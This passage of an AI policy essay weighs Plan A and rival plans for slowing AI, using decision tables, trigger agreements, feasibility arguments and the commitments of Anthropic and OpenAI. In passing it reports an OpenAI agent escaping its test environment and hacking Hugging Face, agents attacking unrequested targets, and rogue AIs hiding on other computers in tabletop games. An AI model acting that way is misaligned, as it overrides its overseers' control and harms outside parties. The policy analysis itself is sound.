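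The 80% standard accounts for part of that gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from the same OpenAI data that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The horizon on real work at a success rate near 50% is therefore a few hours, still far below 27 hours. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may also be impossible, an objection that Naam's post discusses. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

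Naam has good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how reliably AI does ordinary research work. Research may still be speeding up, since an assistant that fails half the time can save months if its failures are easy to spot. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, but warned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the number of experiments run.

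Forecasters' records don't show whether their forecasts should be adjusted toward faster or slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported erring in the opposite direction. In January, her median guess for the longest software time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, but by March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from harder tasks.

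Given this evidence, a baseline that assumes AI will hardly improve, or will contribute nothing to AI research, is no longer defensible. We don't yet know whether the speed-up will keep compounding or how soon AI will match people at choosing what to research. Reasonable people can still put quite different odds on a fast future, so it helps to know how much those odds matter.

### What each mistake would cost

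Suppose a government has three options, and AI progress is either fast, with superintelligence arriving within a few years, or slow. The losses below are invented and cover everything people care about, including lives, freedom and delayed inventions. Let p be the probability of fast progress.

| Option | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
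| Strict plan now | 20 | 10 | 10 + 10p |
| No plan | 60 | 0 | 60p |
| Plan that starts only on agreed triggers | 35 | 1 | 1 + 34p |

The strict plan beats no plan when 10 + 10p is less than 60p, that is, when p is above 0.2. The triggered plan beats no plan when p is above 1/26, or about 0.04, and the strict plan beats the triggered plan when p is above 9/24, or 0.375. Preparing and waiting is therefore the best choice when p is between about 4% and 37.5%.

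With these losses, someone who gives fast progress a 25% chance should still prefer the strict plan to nothing. Thinking that superintelligence probably isn't coming soon therefore doesn't justify having no plan. A sceptic would have to put the chance of fast progress below 4%, or dispute the losses. The losses deserve as much argument as p. If better design halved the strict plan's loss in the slow future to 5, the strict plan would beat having no plan at any probability above 11%.

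Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If p were in that range, the strict plan would be best except at the very bottom. But the table applies only if the strict plan starts in time. If negotiations lasted until 2029 and superintelligence arrived first, the plan's loss in the fast future would be closer to 60 than to 20.

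Someone unwilling to put a number on p could use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that future. If progress is fast, the strict plan is best, with a loss of 20, and the regret is 15 for the triggered plan and 40 for no plan. If progress is slow, having no plan is best, and the regret is 1 for the triggered plan and 10 for the strict plan. The rule favours the strict plan because its largest regret, 10, is the smallest of the three.

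The rule would favour the strict plan even if fast progress had only a 1% chance, which would make the expected loss 10.1 for the strict plan and 0.6 for no plan. Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the rule's answer. Suppose a fourth option, subsidising faster AI development, would lose 90 if progress is fast and gain 7 if it is slow. The strict plan's regret in the slow future rises to 17, while the triggered plan's largest regret stays at 15. The rule now favours the triggered plan, although the subsidy's own largest regret is 70.

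Minimax regret is a reasonable fallback for people who know nothing about the odds. With AI, people disagree about the odds but have a lot of evidence about them. They can use that evidence, without assuming an exact value for p, by calculating expected losses for a range of probabilities and seeing where the best option changes.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Buterin proposes a deal that detractors and worriers would both accept today. They would agree on a list of alarming events, and agree to be much more open to a slowdown or pause if enough of them happened within a set period. His examples are super-pandemics, unemployment above 25%, and something involving "slaughterbots", or small autonomous killer drones. Detractors would sign because they don't expect these events to happen, and worriers because they do. The side that turned out to be right would then have a stronger claim to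 be heard.

Some sceptics already think this way. In an online discussion of Plan A, one promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10% or unemployment above 20%. This sceptic had no firm threshold for security threats, and another reader suggested choosing one for cyberattacks, so as to notice when AI passed it.

Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone should expect people to honour it. He says there is a long history of AI passing supposedly obvious red lines "almost without a second thought". Anthropic has since weakened its commitment to pause if its safeguards proved inadequate, which supports his point.

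We can use the loss table to see how serious this objection is. Suppose that once the triggers occur, governments act with probability h, and that if they don't act, the loss is 60, the same as with no plan. The triggered plan's loss in the fast future is then 60 − 25h, and its expected loss is 1 + (59 − 25h)p.

| Chance that governments act (h) | Range of p in which the triggered plan is best |
| --- | --- |
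| 100% | 4% to 37.5% |
| 50% | 7% to 25% |
| 20% | 17% to 20% |
| Below 16% | None |

Triggers can therefore be worth having even if governments honour them only half the time, but not if governments rarely do. Mowshowitz's own example of Covid suggests that h isn't tiny. Almost everyone dismissed the danger in January and February 2020, but governments then responded, late, on a scale that few had predicted, closing businesses and handing out trillions in cash.

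The bigger problem with Buterin's examples is that they are late signals, because they are all effects of AI on society. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about bottlenecks, those effects could trail far behind what AI can do inside a laboratory. Unemployment might still be normal when a company automates its own research. A trigger that measured AI research directly would give more warning, such as a finding by independent evaluators that AI had, say, tripled the pace of that research for two quarters running. But sceptics would trust this finding less than an unemployment figure, and evaluators would need the right to publish the evidence, which METR didn't have at Anthropic.

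The deal also needs an agreed end date. If the triggers haven't occurred by then, the worriers should have to give something up, such as their support for new limits over the following few years. Otherwise the sceptics gain little by signing.

### Measures that help in either future

Buterin also advocates work that he thinks is clearly worth doing in both worlds. His programme, d/acc, includes provably correct software, secure hardware, protection against pandemics, and reliable supplies of food and other basics. Better pandemic defences, for example, can be funded without first settling the forecast. The programme overlaps a good deal with the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want.

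These measures don't remove the need to choose, however. Suppose they cut the loss by 8 if progress is fast and by 3 if it is slow, whichever plan the government adopts. They would be worth having at any value of p, but the differences between the plans in the table would stay the same. With no other plan, the loss in the fast future would still be 52. Mowshowitz says that such defences won't be enough if superintelligence arrives, and Buterin concedes that there is no "magic 'escape the tradeoff' button" on whether to slow down. Secure software and vaccine stockpiles would help against many attackers, but much less against a system that could outthink the people maintaining them.

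Some cheap preparations do change the comparison, because they make a later slowdown work better. For example, governments cannot start a verified deal without equipment for monitoring data centres. Suppose building it early cuts the triggered plan's loss in the fast future from 35 to 28 and raises its loss in the slow future from 1 to 2. The triggered plan is then best for any p between about 6% and 50%, instead of 4% and 37.5%. For someone who gives fast progress a 45% chance, the best choice changes from the strict plan to the triggered one.

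## How much should the chances of adoption and faithful execution count?

In the comparison of fast and slow futures, a government that chose the strict plan also carried it out. Real governments may never adopt a plan, may adopt only the parts they like, or may drop it after an election. Critics with these doubts often call a plan infeasible, a word that can mean impossible or just unlikely.

The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith separated these two meanings in a 2012 paper, "Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration". Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, make something impossible. Soft constraints, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, make success less likely, and people can often loosen them over time. On this account, one course of action is more feasible than another if the people involved would be more likely to succeed at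 it if they tried.

The condition "given that they try" means that unwillingness alone doesn't make a plan infeasible. If a president called Plan A infeasible because no president would ever propose it, the obstacle would be the president's own decision. The president's advisers therefore shouldn't count that reluctance against the plan. A small campaign group should, because it can't make the decision itself and has to spend its money where it might achieve something.

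Most objections to Plan A concern soft constraints. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* covers one of the more serious objections, that China might accept equality with America in AI but not a deal that locks in American superiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. If so, there is no deal both would sign today. Mowshowitz replies that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing.

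The falling cost of training is the closest thing to a hard constraint. Alexander accepts in *Introducing Plan A* that distrustful countries can no longer make a deal once a university has enough hardware to train a dangerous AI. Plan A may be possible now but not in 20 years.

### Too many things have to go right

Plan A might need a president who wants a deal, a Chinese government that accepts it, money from Congress, monitoring equipment that works, help from other chip-making countries, a later president who keeps the deal, and success in alignment research. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

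The steps are unlikely to be independent. An AI disaster that frightened both governments would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a 75% chance that leaders become seriously alarmed, and that each step has a 95% chance of succeeding if they do and a 35% chance if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35), but all seven now succeed about 52% of the time.

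Links between steps can also make a plan less likely to succeed. A slowdown that prevents disasters may calm the public, who may then see no reason to continue it. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that alignment has to be hard enough for the world to need Plan A, yet easy enough for researchers to solve before the deal breaks down. If all we know is that each of the seven steps has an 80% chance, the chance that they all succeed could be anything from zero to 80%.

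Marius Hobbhahn first reacted to Plan A with a version of this objection, but then decided that the long odds reflected a hard problem rather than a bad plan. Damian Tatum, another reader quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that if the situation is as grim as he believes, every winning scenario involves many things going unexpectedly well. Tyler John shared Hobbhahn's first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans". When a plan depends on a long chain of steps, it seems right to me to look for a plan that needs fewer, without assuming that the default needs none.

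### The authors' odds

Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces his figures. The first column of numbers gives the range of five authors' estimates. The other two columns give Lifland's own estimates, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. Plan C+ is Plan C with domestic regulation added.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
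| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D, open race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan S has no row because the authors count it under "other". Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, and the other four give it 25% to 30%.

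The 5–20% range for Plan A that 80,000 Hours reported is slightly higher, and the estimates have changed with events. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In an August interview, the host of Lawfare's podcast read out Kokotajlo's revised estimates, which had risen from 15% to 18% for Plan A and fallen from 30% to 20% for Plan D.

Lifland gave a 42% chance of a great future, far below the 95% that a co-author gave for a world that carries out Plan A well for ten years. Some of the gap may be disagreement between authors, but much of it is probably the difference between attempting a plan and executing it well.

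A low chance of adoption is a weaker argument against campaigning for a plan than it looks, because what matters is how much the campaign can raise that chance. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 points, while moving it to Plan C+ adds 0.15 points. A campaign for domestic regulation (Plan C+) would therefore do more good than a campaign for Plan A if it could shift a little over twice as much probability. It may well be able to, since domestic regulation doesn't need China's agreement. The two campaigns may also help each other, if Kokotajlo is right that domestic regulation would make a deal with China easier to reach.

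### Half a plan

These odds cover only full adoption or none, but governments often adopt part of a proposal. Suppose a modest plan has a 60% chance of adoption and, if adopted, would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A more ambitious plan would cut the risk by 40 points if fully adopted, but has only a 10% chance of full adoption and a 30% chance of partial adoption.

| Plan | From full adoption | From partial adoption | Expected cut in risk |
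| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | 60% × 5 = 3 | None | 3 points |
| Ambitious, if the partial version cuts risk by 15 points | 10% × 40 = 4 | 30% × 15 = 4.5 | 8.5 points |
| Ambitious, if the partial version raises risk by 10 points | 10% × 40 = 4 | 30% × −10 = −3 | 1 point |

The ambitious plan is better unless its partial version raises the risk by more than about 3.3 points. Even someone who knew exactly how the full version would work couldn't tell which plan to support without studying the partial version. Judging a proposal therefore requires judging its degraded versions too, especially when they are more likely than the original.

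Ryan Greenblatt's claim that Plan A survives partial or poor implementation is therefore one of the most important about it. He adds that badly executed versions can develop into better ones. That is plausible for chip tracking, since inspectors who find 80% of the chips in the first year can keep looking for the rest in the second.

Some readers expect governments to adopt only the parts of a proposal that increase their own power. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that governments have an incentive to gain control, citing Covid, and that the agency best suited to regulating AI, the National Security Agency, already has too much power. Such a government might keep a proposal's monitoring measures and drop any that would expose its own conduct.

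Something similar happened in one of the team's tabletop games that began with an informal deal. Researchers aligned the AIs, but the American president used them to become a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A is nevertheless very good protection against dictatorship, because slower progress stops anyone from building a decisive lead and transparency makes it much harder for a president to secretly train AIs for personal ends.

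But Kokotajlo also thinks transparency is the part of Plan A least likely to happen. If he is right on both points, the most likely partial version lacks one of the main protections against abuse. Greenblatt includes "(very strong) transparency" in the plan's core, so his claim offers little support for versions without it. It is more convincing for versions that keep the transparency but miss some chips or start late.

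### The dry tinder problem

A partial version could also let data centres multiply without any means of destroying them if the deal ends. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times faster, so 100 times as much makes it about ten times faster. If going from automated AI research to superintelligence would otherwise have taken a year, it would take about five weeks with 100 times the compute.

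Tom Davidson, a researcher who calls this accumulated compute "dry tinder", doubts that the plan's threat of mutual destruction would solve the problem. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that destroying data centres would immediately harm a country's own citizens and companies. It also would not help China win the race, because the United States is ahead and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere first. The threat works only while both governments remain convinced that a fast race is unacceptably dangerous, and a new president might not share that view.

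One way to make the collapse of a deal less dangerous is to restrict new compute and worry less about better algorithms. If the deal broke down, companies would still have to build the data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo is sympathetic but sees a drawback. A safer design might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one, and the world could build it much sooner if compute kept growing.

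Plan B holds up worse than Plan A when it isn't carried out faithfully. According to Hamamoto, the proposal itself warns that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The result would have all the disadvantages of the open race, along with more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China.

### How ready is verification?

Governments could start counting chips with little new technology. In the scenario, companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips declare them first, and within a year the rule covers anyone with more than about 2,800. Inspectors visit the other side's data centres while analysts compare the declarations with sales records.

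Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between them, so that a data centre can still run a model for customers but would be extremely inefficient at training a new one. In July 2026, Alexander estimated that the necessary monitoring equipment was one to two years away. 80,000 Hours estimates that it would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build the devices and work out their flaws, so these are forecasts about equipment that nobody has yet used to enforce a treaty.

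Checking a model's goals is further off. A commenter on another AI Futures Project post cites an Anthropic paper from July as finding that researchers can inspect less than a tenth of a model's activity in this way. Inspectors may therefore be able to confirm that a rival hasn't trained a forbidden model well before they can confirm that a permitted one is honest. A slowdown can begin with only the first ability, but ending it safely requires something closer to the second.

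### How long would a deal last?

The arms control agreements Alexander cites as precedents lasted for very different lengths of time. START and its successor New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear deal lasted only about two years before a new American president withdrew from it. Plan A is more like New START, because each side would inspect the other and have something to lose, but one change of government could still end it.

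The authors use this history to argue against Plan S. They are sympathetic to a shutdown and say it might even be better than Plan A, but they expect that even a well-run one "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Until then, alignment researchers would have only old models to study, so the next race would begin with less knowledge of safety than it would after a decade of Plan A. Kokotajlo adds that governments under Plan A could adjust the speed of open research to stay ahead of any secret project, while a full stop would let a secret project catch up.

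One co-author estimates a 50% chance that a slowdown breaks down or degrades badly within ten years, which is about 7% a year. At that yearly risk, a shutdown would have only a 12.5% chance of lasting 30 years. To have an even chance, it would need a yearly risk of about 2.3%, a third as high.

Supporters of a shutdown (Plan S) have reason to expect a lower risk because its rule is simple: "Train no new frontier models until there is a very strong consensus that it's safe." A large training run would plainly break it. Under Plan A, regulators have to keep deciding which algorithms and safety cases are acceptable while companies push to continue and compute accumulates. Each decision could be wrong or start a dispute. The authors concede that Plan S would be harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to botch.

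Human cloning is an encouraging precedent, and the sketch of Plan S includes a similar taboo among computer scientists. But cloning people had no prospect of giving a government military superiority or a company trillions of dollars. Simplicity makes a rule easier to monitor but no less tempting to break. I expect a shutdown would face fewer disputes over what the rules mean and more pressure to abandon them, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable.

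The comparison also depends on what remains if a deal collapses. A failed shutdown would return the world to roughly its present position, with somewhat better algorithms and whatever safety research people had done. A failed Plan A would leave much better safety research but also, unless the destruction mechanism worked, far more compute for the next race. A deal can be worth having even if it ends early. One reader describes Plan A as giving up some of America's lead to gain several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave.

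### Adoption in a crisis

Milton Friedman argued that real political change happens in crises, so the present odds of adoption are a poor guide to what governments will do later. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted the unemployment benefits that Donald Trump signed into law that March. Mowshowitz didn't predict them either, but he thinks people should have seen that long lockdowns would lead to something similar, so the useful forecast was about what a government would do if the virus spread.

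Suppose there is a 50% chance of a serious AI crisis while there is still time to act. Without a crisis, a plan has a 2% chance of adoption. In a crisis, it has a 30% chance if somebody has already worked out the details, and 10% if nobody has. The overall chance is then 16% with preparation and 6% without it. The chance of adoption depends partly on the work people put into the plan, so it would be a mistake to abandon that work because the chance is low today.

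The Hugging Face incident has already had a small effect of this kind. *AI #179 Part 2*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to the incident and to concerns about models with weak safeguards. But passing a bill is much harder than introducing one, and negotiating with China would be harder still.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's blog disagree about how fast Congress could act. One thinks an enforceable rule would take four to six years, and notes that even the Sarbanes–Oxley Act took about eight months after Enron's collapse. Another replies that Congress passed emergency bills within days after 9/11 and during Covid. Both can be right, because writing a law takes much less time than creating an agency that can enforce it. Acting quickly also has risks. The Patriot Act, which President Bush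 signed 45 days after the 9/11 attacks, greatly expanded government surveillance. A frightened Congress might well choose the version of Plan A that the plan's critics fear.

A crisis may also come too late. Kokotajlo says that leaders in the team's roughly 100 games often let AI development go unchecked and then reversed course after an incident, usually too late. About four games ended with an international agreement similar to Plan A. Governments reached these agreements because a rogue AI was loose on the internet, but the AI was still hiding on other people's computers, and the United States, China or both were running secret projects on smuggled chips. A government can sign an agreement within weeks of such a shock, but the monitoring equipment takes one to two years to build and test.

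## Does it matter who makes the proposal and what binds them?

A company can drop its own safety policy more easily than a new president can abandon a treaty, because the people who wrote the policy can rewrite it. Such a policy is credible when the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Economists call a promise that meets this test a credible commitment.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) why sincere promises often fail this test. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they correctly expect that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building a levee to letting them flood. The government meant what it said, but its best policy changed once the houses were built.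 Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

An AI company can have the same problem. Suppose it promises in January to stop training for three months if a model turns out to be dangerous, and in June one does. Stopping while its rivals continue would cost it $6 billion in lost sales, while breaking the promise would cost $2 billion through lost trust and departing staff, so it keeps training. Investors and rivals could have worked this out in January, so the promise may never have changed what they did.

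With these invented figures, three remedies seem possible. A law could add a $10 billion fine (California's current maximum of $1 million would make no difference). Rivals could agree to stop too, which might reduce the cost of stopping to $1 billion, less than the cost of breaking the promise. Or the company could give the decision to someone who doesn't bear the cost, much as governments let independent central banks set interest rates.

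### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause commitment from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its announcement also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet some of the old policy's higher requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

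Some of these reasons reflect things the company learned. For instance, the difficulty of interpreting tests became clearer as models improved. But Anthropic could have made the argument about less careful rivals when it first made the promise. The promise earned the company trust early, while the burden of keeping it would have come later, which is the usual pattern of time inconsistency. Keeping the promise may still have been wrong. If a lone pause would make the world less safe, the mistake was to promise one without conditions.

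Anthropic's critics also remember a less formal assurance. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was never a hard public commitment. Calling it a broken promise is therefore unfair, but it gave people who relied on it little indication of what Anthropic would do once it could take the lead.

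On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision as evidence. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and the Center counted over 1,000 of them within a week. The February decision is good evidence that competition can lead Anthropic to weaken its voluntary commitments, but weaker evidence that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, since Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened their pause commitments too.

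### What Amodei promises and what he asks for

Two months earlier, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for slower progress in AI capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents behind the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

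His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress, needs cooperation from other companies in democratic countries and probably help from their governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third needs agreement with authoritarian governments.

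*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier, including government power to block risky training. Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing in June (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The power to block matters a great deal. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework built around mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and found that CAISI could not stop a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the rule would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to keep up.

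Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest and moved staff to security work, where they fixed over 18,000 problems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

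How much would a wait slow things down? If a new model makes research s times as fast as the previous model did, a wait of W days delays the next model by:

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

During the wait, the company does W days of research at the old speed, which the new model would have finished in W/s days.

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
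| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore slows development little when each model helps only slightly in building the next, and more when self-improvement takes off, which is sensible for a speed limit. But 14 days is very short. If AI could design its successor almost instantly, a company following the 14-day wait could still go through 26 generations in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to four to six.

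The short wait is easier to keep to. Amodei says it may get longer, but Anthropic can also shorten it. The training delay was a bigger sacrifice for the company. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though a company about to train its most valuable model also has a commercial reason to fix its security first.

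### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's sequel. They propose continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and think every leading developer should be willing to promise the same.

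That promise binds OpenAI to very little so far. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and says this had "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that the company will sometimes stop for a while after a serious incident, but not that it would stop at a limit when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

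In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are sufficient, but the same two principles could be strict if an outside body decided. In an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically but admitted that they didn't know how to design a mechanism for this. In the current proposal, they again leave the decision to society and still propose no mechanism.

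They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. It gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

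In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered for the company. He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the measure excellent for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

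These problems arise because perplexity measures only the first of two training stages. A model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. A company could stop just short of the limit and put its remaining computing power into the second stage, which would make the model more capable without changing its score. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar problem with laws that focus on the scale of the first stage, because companies were already finding other ways to improve their models.

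Kaplan's objection defeats a limit based on perplexity alone, but not the whole idea, because Pachocki's version allows for other measurements too. A limit could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model and a cap on the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should design the rules. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He describes Anthropic as winning the race, and notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public.

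Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for their jobs, but that if Anthropic's funders match the engineers' pay, they gain influence over the findings. He expects the evaluators to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

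METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports him, since the company redacted much of the evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. But METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. A captured auditor would probably not have negotiated those terms. Anthropic's plan to invite evaluators from several organisations would help if one of them became too friendly, but it wouldn't stop the company from ending their access, though a law could. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers, and that it might be faster and more independent than private firms.

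Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. Even in September, Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November he also asked for powers that would constrain Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm. A company seeking easy rules for itself would more likely have asked for the opposite.

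That also weakens the charge from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. This means that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself, often by keeping out new competitors. Parts of the plan could do this. If an audit cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice, while a start-up with $100 million would spend a fifth of its revenue. Exempting small developers would fix most of that. The wait before using a new model is different, because it would most disadvantage whoever has the strongest model.

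A coordinated slowdown could still help the leaders by preserving their lead. Amodei wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which critics can read as an admission of self-interest. But a company is more likely to keep a promise that does it little harm than one that would ruin it. So the lack of sacrifice makes Amodei's motives suspect and also makes his support for a coordinated slowdown more believable.

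### When motive is evidence

A proposer's motive is irrelevant when everyone can check the reasoning. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI and may have enjoyed finding fault with OpenAI's measure, but anyone who knows how developers train models can confirm that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. Karpf and Sacks both suspect that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic. Karpf concludes that the government should be tougher on the industry, while Sacks objects to the regulation itself, so a government can't decide what to do from that suspicion alone.

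When outsiders can't check a claim, they should consider the motives of whoever makes it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe, and that its developer would announce it was safe whenever it was, but also in 60% of cases where it wasn't. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 62.5%. If an evaluator with nothing to gain would pass 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval should raise the estimate to about 90%.

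By the same reasoning, an admission that hurts a company deserves more belief than a boast, but the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A warning that a model is dangerously powerful can also serve as an advertisement, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype when it warns about AI.

Most of what the two companies promised in November rests on facts that only they can see.

| Promise or claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
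| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic gives evaluators access | Whether they publish, and whether they report redactions | The redacted evidence, and whether the access will last |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | Almost nothing, unless evaluators may publish the dates | When the wait begins, and which models count as advancing the frontier |
| Anthropic postponed training | Whether its next model comes out late | Whether training would otherwise have begun in November |
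| OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control | Nothing yet | What it would count as losing control |
| OpenAI supports limits based on perplexity | Whether it names a limit | How it calculates its scores, and how much training follows |
| Both companies want binding rules | Which bills they support or oppose | What they say to legislators in private |

Anthropic has started to disclose more about its work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures are useful, and outside evaluators are meant to monitor them, but until they do, readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

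Readers can also use a proposer's motives to work out where to look for omissions. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't set an initial limit, name an inspector or specify a penalty, all of which would constrain OpenAI. They may only have wanted to start a discussion, but a reader should still ask for those details before giving the company credit for restraint.

### Alone, together or not at all

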